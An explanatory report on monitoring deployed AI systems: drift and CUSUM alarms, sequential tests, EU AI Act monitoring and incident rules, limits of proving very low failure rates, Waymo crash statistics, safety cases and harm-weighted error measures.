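Measured errors are the most direct signal of performance, but they depend on ground truth, which the system itself can distort. If a program correctly warns that a patient is about to get worse and nurses prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Input drift needs no ground truth. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares today's mix of cases with the mix in the test by adding up one term for each kind of case:

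PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the share of that kind of case in the test and a is its share now. In the ambulance service's test, 6% of calls came from outlying villages. If new housing raises this to 20%, the index is

(0.20 − 0.06) × ln(0.20/0.06) + (0.80 − 0.94) × ln(0.80/0.94) ≈ 0.19

An index value between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates a moderate change, by a widely used rule of thumb. But the index measures only changes in the inputs, which can be a poor guide to changes in the errors. If the service starts recording street names in capitals, the inputs change completely, but the estimates may be just as accurate as before. Someone who tests 50 variables each week at the usual 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a week.

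An operator can go further and estimate performance without ground truth by combining old results with the new mix. The ambulance program was within three minutes on 80% of village calls and about 98.1% of the others. With villages at 20% of calls, the service would expect

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 98.1% ≈ 94.5%

This is below the required 95%, even though the drift counted as moderate. The service can calculate this figure before it has any new arrival times. The estimate is rough because the test included only 60 village calls. The village rate could be anywhere between 70% and 90%, which would put the overall figure between 92.5% and 96.5%.

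A second method estimates accuracy from the system's own confidence. If the system's stated probabilities have matched its success rate in the past and now average 93%, the operator expects about 93% of its answers to be right.

Both methods assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same, so, like the PSI, they would miss the closed bridge. Signals that need no ground truth are still useful for deciding where to collect it. For example, the ambulance service could use them to decide to check village calls first.

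### When to raise an alarm

The hospital's nurses check 100 summaries a day and normally find about two errors. An alarm set to go off at five errors in a day would go off by chance about every 20 days. Raising the limit to seven would reduce this to about once in 250 days, but if the error rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would take more than nine days on average to go off. Five errors every day for a week would be a strong sign of trouble, but would not set off the alarm.

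The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, makes use of that information. It is a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct summary. Each step is the logarithm of a ratio, namely the probability of the result at the rate the hospital wants to detect, 4%, divided by its probability at the baseline of 2%:

error: ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ +0.693

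correct summary: ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.0206

The score never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 5. It takes about 34 correct summaries to cancel one error, and eight errors in a row are enough to set off the alarm. At the baseline error rate, the steps average −0.00634 per case, so the score usually stays low. At a 4% error rate, they average +0.00793, so the score climbs.

With h as the threshold, the standard approximations are:

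cases until detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1)/0.00793 = 4.007/0.00793 ≈ 500

cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/0.00634 = 142.4/0.00634 ≈ 22,000

How long this takes depends on how many labelled cases the hospital has, meaning cases for which someone has established the correct answer.

| Labelled cases a day | Average time to detect a doubled error rate | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
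| 100 | 5 days | 220 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 2,200 days, or about 6 years |

(The approximations ignore the fact that the last error usually carries the score past 5. Allowing for this gives roughly 540 and 29,000 cases.)

With 1,000 letters a day, a five-day delay means about 100 more bad summaries than usual, and a 50-day delay means about 1,000 more. Cutting the nurses' checking time by nine tenths therefore leads to about 900 extra bad summaries each time the error rate doubles. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would let the hospital detect the change sooner, after about 260 labelled cases, but would cause more false alarms. There would be one every 2,500 cases, or every 25 days at 100 cases a day.

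The hospital could also apply CUSUM to the model judge's flags, with 6.5% as the baseline and 8.0% as the rate to detect. Detection would take about 2,300 judged summaries instead of 500 labelled ones. Because the judge can check all 1,000 summaries a day, the alarm would come after two or three days, with a false alarm about every three months. This works only as long as the judge doesn't change.

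CUSUM's false alarm rate is sensitive to the baseline error rate. If the true rate was 2.4% all along, which is consistent with the results of the silent run, the hospital would have a false alarm about every 5,400 labelled cases (roughly every eight weeks at 100 cases a day) instead of every 22,000. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If illegible letters arrive in batches, errors will cluster and false alarms will be more common.

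### Newer sequential tests

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look at the data. If an operator recalculates it every day, it will eventually exclude the true rate by chance. CUSUM keeps such false alarms far apart on average. Many recent sequential tests instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the data.

One family of these tests works like a series of bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each correct summary multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

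0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so the hospital can't expect to gain, and at lower rates it expects to lose. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The nurses can look after every letter and raise an alarm at 20, with no more than a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

The guarantee requires that the probability of an error on the next sampled letter never exceeds 2%, whatever came before, but errors need not be independent. A week in which the probability temporarily rises above 2% would violate this condition, so the operator has to decide whether it wants to be alerted to such weeks.

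The simple version of the test is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 10,000 labelled cases at the baseline rate, the logarithm of the stake has fallen by about 63. If the error rate then doubled, it would take more than 8,000 further cases for the stake to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this because its score can't go below zero. Some newer tests regularly start fresh bets and add them together, so they detect late changes quickly, but they control how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

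Other tests don't need a known baseline rate. They check whether the old and new cases could plausibly have come in any order, a property called exchangeability. Pan and colleagues warn that live data often lack this property because successive cases depend on one another. Monday's letters may differ from Saturday's every week, so a test that compares single days could raise a false alarm. Comparing whole weeks avoids this problem but takes longer.

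### Monitoring duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education and law enforcement, to monitor them. A provider is broadly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, and the monitoring effort should be proportionate to the risk.

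This goes further than handling complaints, since the provider can't just wait for reports. But the article sets no sample size, error rate or rule for alarms. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the European Commission's draft reporting guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets reporting deadlines that run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

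| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of laws that protect individuals | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The Act generally sets shorter reporting deadlines for worse incidents, though it allows more time to report a death than a disrupted power grid. All three deadlines are maximums. A provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects this. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Medical devices have their own incident rules, so for AI in those devices the article covers only breaches of fundamental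 rights.

The deadlines begin only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they do nothing about a failure that nobody detects.

It is unclear whether these duties apply yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and the requirements they must meet. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in most products covered by EU safety law.

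That follows from the dates, but the duties have little to apply to so far. The rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk don't apply yet, and neither do the requirements a provider is supposed to monitor it against. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. So few providers will probably have an enforceable duty before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on serious incidents was due by August 2025, but the final version was still unpublished in the summer of 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

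## The case that tests and monitoring cannot establish very low rates of severe failure

The hospital's nurses, who check 100 summaries a day, can detect a doubling of a 2% error rate within about a week. But if one summary in a million left out an allergy and the patient died as a result, there would be a death about every three years, and the nurses would check such a summary only about once in 27 years. Since the early 1990s, some software reliability engineers have argued that no practical amount of testing or monitoring can show that the worst failures are as rare as they need to be. They don't claim that such systems are unsafe.

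### The rule of three

Suppose a program has gone through n trials without a catastrophic failure. If its chance of failing is p on every trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

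p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. These bounds hold only if the trials resemble real use and somebody would recognise a failure.

The rule makes modest claims easy to support. To show that fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 contains a certain error, the nurses need 3,000 summaries without that error, which takes them a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require three million, which would take 82 years.

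For a system that runs continuously, the failure rate is measured per hour instead of per trial. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures, the most severe class, to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Showing this takes about three billion hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 342 years.

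The target is less excessive than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so if the limit for each were much looser, their combined failures would cause crashes.

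### Butler and Finelli on ways to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) whether engineers could avoid such long tests. Their example was a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour mission. Someone who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

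Even if engineers fix each bug as it appears, reaching a very low failure rate can take impractically long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

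Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run

At one run a second, this is about one system failure in 100 million hours, a rate calculated from versions that anyone could test. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson had already tested by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so teams working separately can make mistakes on the same ones.

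A test that shows no joint failures doesn't establish that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and run much faster in a test than in use. If their example system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing would drop to 1.3 years. The exception covers some AI systems, such as a model that approves a few large bank transfers a day, provided someone can tell whether each simulated approval was right.

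Computing has become far cheaper since then. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that very long simulated tests are now feasible. But they say that doubts about the test itself then matter more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator leaves out a condition that makes the program fail once in 10,000 hours of real use. The expected failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one failure per million hours, even if the simulation ran for a billion hours without a failure. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

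### Why a change weakens earlier evidence

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

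Those hours are evidence only about the version that ran. A repair usually helps, but it can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the original. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to regain full confidence in a safety-critical program is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

Repairs also bring less and less benefit, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

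This is a serious problem for AI systems that change often. A developer that runs 10,000 copies day and night and releases a new version every month collects about 7.3 million hours of operation per version. Even if there are no failures, the developer can only claim, by the rule of three, a rate of no more than one failure in 2.4 million hours, which is about 400 times short of the aviation target. An engineer who edits three lines of ordinary code can often show which functions the edit affects and keep the evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so it is hard to tell which of the old evidence still applies.

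### A forecast about driverless cars

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. They started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and the rule of three gives their best-known figure:

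3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive about 274 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths, which human drivers would cause in roughly 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, so the researchers called it "an impossible proposition" to demonstrate safety this way before release. At the time, Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not be enough to draw statistical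 conclusions about safety.

### What the crash data show so far

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most. The crash counts below are derived from its published rates and differences.

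| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 | about 58 |

Three crashes are enough to judge the bottom row because human drivers would have had many more. The 95% confidence interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 serious crashes would be 85% fewer than expected from human drivers over the distance Waymo drove.

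There is much less data for single cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. But by the rule of three, the upper bound there is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but it drove 67 million miles there, so the upper bound is about 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

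Deaths are too rare to judge from Waymo's 271 million miles, and its main comparison counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect only about three deaths over that distance. That rate also covers freeways and country roads, so it is not a good match for city driving. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Some types of crash are also too rare to judge. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

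These are the company's own figures, and they contain errors in both directions. The human count of serious crashes leaves out those that nobody reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it lists the severity as unknown if it can't get one in time. Because the count is only three, reclassifying a few crashes would change the rate considerably.

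IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund, reached a similar result in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. In Austin, the study found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, in which human drivers would have had two or three such crashes. No other company had published enough mileage for a comparison.

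Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would use data on deaths to demonstrate safety before release. Waymo collected its miles largely by carrying passengers, and took ten years to approach the lowest of their mileage figures. Paddock's remark about 10 million miles was too pessimistic for injuries. At the rates in the table, Waymo would have about 7 injury crashes in 10 million miles, compared with 38 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. As Waymo points out, a comparison takes fewer miles to become conclusive when the two rates differ greatly.

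Littlewood and Strigini's point about changes still applies. Waymo kept updating its software over the 271 million miles, so no single version has a record that long.

### Limits, safeguards and safety cases

If nobody can show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers can design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline under which no safety analysis could assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from something other than the software.

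For an AI system, the simplest way to do this is to limit what it can do. If a customer service agent can't refund more than £100 without a person's approval, no single mistaken refund can cost more than £100, however often the agent errs. Pan and colleagues advise operators to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account. They also want a separate program, which the agent can't switch off or alter, to check each action before it takes effect. Such limits make a system less useful, and some systems can't work under strict ones. For example, a taxi would be too slow to be useful if it could travel only at speeds that couldn't hurt anyone. Waymo instead limits its cars to city roads that it has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

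Independent safeguards replace one untestable claim with several testable ones. The hospital might use 3,000 summaries to show that the language model omits an allergy less than once in 1,000 letters. It might then use 3,000 staged prescriptions to show that the pharmacy's software misses a known allergy less than once in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous prescription gets through less than once in a million letters, and the hospital has shown this with 6,000 trials instead of three million.

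But the pharmacy software checks the patient's record for allergies, and sometimes only the referral letter mentions one. If that is true of a tenth of the allergies the model omits, the software can't catch them, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 10,000. The hospital would have to study the model's actual omissions to find this out, and it has few to study. AI checkers have a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so an operator can't simply multiply their failure rates. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) likewise regard software components as particularly prone to failing together.

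Engineers may also be able to prove that a simple safeguard is correct. Littlewood and Strigini note that some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code. A proof that a program has no faults would support a claim about any failure rate, however low, although it would cover only a formal description of the program and its surroundings. Nobody could prove that a language model has no faults, because language models are known to make mistakes, but such a proof might be possible for a rule that blocks refunds above £100.

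The developer can combine all of this in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's case might begin with the claim that no patient will receive a dangerous drug because of a summary. It would then give the two test results, the argument that the model and the pharmacy software fail independently, and the conditions that would make the case out of date, such as a new model. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by asking about allergies that appear only in the letter. Waymo says that it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its system is ready for the road, and it uses its crash data as a check afterwards.

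A safety case does not remove the uncertainty. The developer usually writes it, and a well-organised argument can still omit an important hazard. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation rules that required good development practice because nobody could measure such low failure rates. They objected that good practice doesn't show that the rate is low enough. A safety case that rests mainly on the quality of the development process has the same defect. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to state how confident they were in each claim.

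### Using minor failures to predict severe ones

Minor failures are common enough to count, so a developer might use them to estimate how often severe ones occur. Waymo's figures allow a rough test of this method. Human drivers have about 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 with any injury, or 5.7%. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only about three were. If the true expected number were 10, three or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time.

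The estimate correctly showed that Waymo's cars were safer, but it was about three times too high. One likely reason is that the cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Their injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human level, but their front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below. Here the error made Waymo look worse than it was. If a system had mainly eliminated harmless mistakes, the same method would make its severe failures look rarer than they are.

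Some proxies are further removed from harm. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, with no clear trend at Waymo or Zoox. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling these events with collisions unless an explicit model connects the two, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Minor events are useful for finding faults, but a developer who infers a severe failure rate from them needs evidence that both have the same causes. (ERRORQUAKE is an attempt to make this kind of prediction for errors by language models.)

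### Starting from prior knowledge

An observer rarely starts with no opinion at all, and Bayesian statistics allows earlier knowledge to count. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior knowledge is worth b hours of failure-free running, and the probability of another t hours without a failure becomes

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

If an engineer already believes that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, then b = 1,000,000. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure raises the figure to 1,001,000 hours. The test adds almost nothing, so anyone who doubts the engineer's original belief has no reason to accept the conclusion.

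That belief might come from a developer's good record. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their target, and nothing else is known about the process, the standard estimate of the probability that the next will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. This leaves a one in twelve chance that the product misses a target of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also treats the new product as similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

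Prior knowledge is more useful for modest claims. Waymo's record is a good reason to expect that its next software version will also injure fewer people than human drivers do, and a few million miles of driving would reveal a large error in that expectation. The record can't support a similar expectation about deaths, because the earlier versions didn't drive enough miles to establish their death rate either.

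### Extrapolating from the tail of test results

Some successes are much closer to failure than others, but a count of failures leaves this difference out. Jones and colleagues (2025) use it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model produces a specific harmful output, even if that probability is far too small for the output to appear in an ordinary test. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extrapolate to the much larger number that the model will receive once deployed. They report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

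Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a one in a million chance of producing instructions for a poison. Someone who ran each query once would almost certainly see no failure. If the highest probability grows a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have a chance of about 1%. If it grows only tenfold each time, the chance will be 0.01%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this growth rate, which the developer has to estimate from a few of the riskiest queries.

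This method goes further than the rule of three because it also uses information from queries that didn't fail, but it is doubtful that it can support claims about the rarest failures. Butler and Finelli warned that a model that fits observable failure rates may be wrong about rates too low to observe, and that no feasible experiment would reveal the error. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts over a thousandfold range, but forecasts well beyond that range remain unchecked. The test queries must also resemble those that users will send, including users trying to cause harm. And the developer has to specify the harmful output in advance, so the method cannot estimate the rate of failures that nobody has thought of.

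## The case for weighting failures by the harm they can cause

Tests, monitoring and crash records produce counts of failures that someone must interpret. Many engineers and doctors think each failure should be weighted by the harm it causes or could cause.

Proponents of weighting failures by harm argue that organisations measure a deployed system to make decisions, such as whether to keep, restrict or replace it. Good decisions depend on how each option would affect people. Counting every failure equally means treating them all as equally harmful, so that a missed heart attack matters no more than a misspelt name. Almost nobody believes this, so more harmful failures should get more weight.

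Failures don't always need to be weighted by harm. Engineers also count failures to find bugs, and for that purpose a harmless error can be as informative as a dangerous one. Reporting each kind of failure separately also avoids assuming that all kinds are equally serious. But a manager choosing between two systems still has to weigh one kind of failure against another, even without assigning numerical weights.

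NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework, says that risks of serious injury or death call for "the most urgent prioritization". *Manage*, a chapter of NIST's Playbook, adds that more serious risks receive more oversight and resources.

### Expected loss

The usual way to combine frequency and harm is the expected loss, which is the sum, over all kinds of failure, of probability times severity:

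expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The modern form of the idea owes much to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario s has a probability p and a level of damage x, and the risk is the whole list of triplets (s, p, x). Multiplying p by x for each scenario and adding the results gives the expected loss.

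Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" was a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve showing how likely the damage is to reach each level; the expected loss is only the mean of that curve. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless credit them with the "probability times consequence" definition. To score an AI agent's safety, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the product from 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity weight of 1, therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, always with the lowest weight of 0.25.

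Still, when two risk curves cross, neither system is clearly riskier. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce each curve to one number to compare them, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, likewise presents expected damage as one of several measures.

Suppose the ambulance service also runs an advice line for minor complaints and wants a system to pick out the few callers who need an ambulance. The service tests two systems on the same 10,000 calls, 200 of which are emergencies.

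| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 270 | 495 |
| All errors | 300 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 100, the losses are

A: 270 × 1 + 30 × 100 = 3,270

B: 495 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 995

System A makes fewer errors but does more than three times as much harm. The service doesn't have to agree on the figure of 100 to reach this verdict. With w as the weight of a missed emergency, the losses are equal when

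270 + 30w = 495 + 5w, so w = 9

System B is better if a missed emergency counts for more than nine false alarms. One doctor might count a missed emergency as 20 false alarms and another as 1,000, but both would choose system B.

A weighted total is less certain than a plain count because it depends mainly on a few severe failures. The 95% confidence interval for missed emergencies is about 20 to 43 for system A and about 2 to 12 for system B. Even if the true numbers are 20 for system A and 12 for system B, system A's loss is still larger, at about 2,300 compared with about 1,700.

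Real systems with matching error rates can also differ in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports two open-weight language models with error rates of about 59% that agreed to within the third decimal place, but one had a heavier tail of severe errors.

### When to raise an alert

The same weights determine how likely an emergency has to be before the program should raise an alert. Let p be the probability that a caller has an emergency, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed emergency. An alert is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent has an expected loss of p × C_FN. Raising an alert is the better choice when

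(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an emergency does 100 times as much harm as sending an unneeded ambulance, the program should send one whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1/101, or about 1%. A caller who is 98% likely to be fine should therefore get an ambulance, because the remaining 2% is above that threshold.

Weighting a classifier's errors by the harm they can cause is called cost-sensitive classification. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a 50% probability threshold, which is right only if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

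The cost can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate payment earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one has a benefit of $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 23%, and a $2,000 payment if the probability is at least 2.9%.

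A developer could instead account for the harm of each type of error by changing the training data. If the developer kept only one in 100 of the non-emergency calls, a 50% threshold would in theory act like a 1% threshold on the original data. Elkan proved the general formula for this rebalancing but argued that it has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods. Elkan recommends training on the original data and then applying the threshold to the program's probabilities.

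Those probabilities must be accurate, but small ones are hard to check. The service would need about 9,500 callers with a stated risk of 1% to confirm that their actual rate of emergencies is 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

Costs must also be measured from a common baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a well-known set of German loan data. Its cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the 1 should be recorded as a profit on each good loan instead. The mistake doesn't affect which loans the bank should approve, because either way it should refuse when the chance of default is above one in six. It does distort comparisons of losses over time when the mix of customers changes.

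### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors may find it hard to say how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. They can more easily say how likely cancer must be before they would do a biopsy, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the second answer implies the first. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%. That doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

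With p_t as this threshold and N as the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Vickers and colleagues compare the last term to an exchange rate that converts false positives into the unit of true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a study of AI in breast screening, traces the formula to Peirce in 1884.

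On the advice line, system A finds 170 of the 200 emergencies and system B finds 195. At a threshold of 10%, their net benefits are equal:

A: (170 − 270/9)/10,000 = 0.0140

B: (195 − 495/9)/10,000 = 0.0140

This is again the break-even weight of 9. At a threshold of 1/101, system A scores 0.0167 and system B scores 0.0190. On the same set of cases, net benefit always ranks systems in the same order as expected loss. Its advantage is that it has a natural zero, which is the score for never raising an alert. The service can also compare both systems with sending an ambulance to every caller, which scores 0.0102 at the lower threshold.

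A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. System B's curve would be higher at thresholds below 10%, and system A's would be higher above 10%. People who disagree about the harm can each see which system is better at the threshold they would choose. If one system is best at every reasonable threshold, they can agree to use it without settling that disagreement.

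Machine learning researchers more often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 weights a miss and a false alarm equally, so system A scores 0.53 and system B scores 0.44. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) shows the same problem with four hypothetical cancer tests, in a setting where 20% of patients have cancer. F1 was highest for a test that misses 40% of cancers and lowest for one that misses 1%. Net benefit reversed the order at thresholds of 5% and 10%.

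A variant of the F score gives sensitivity extra weight, but Assel and Vickers found that a weight giving the right ranking at one cancer rate gave the wrong ranking at another. Vickers helped invent decision curves and so isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

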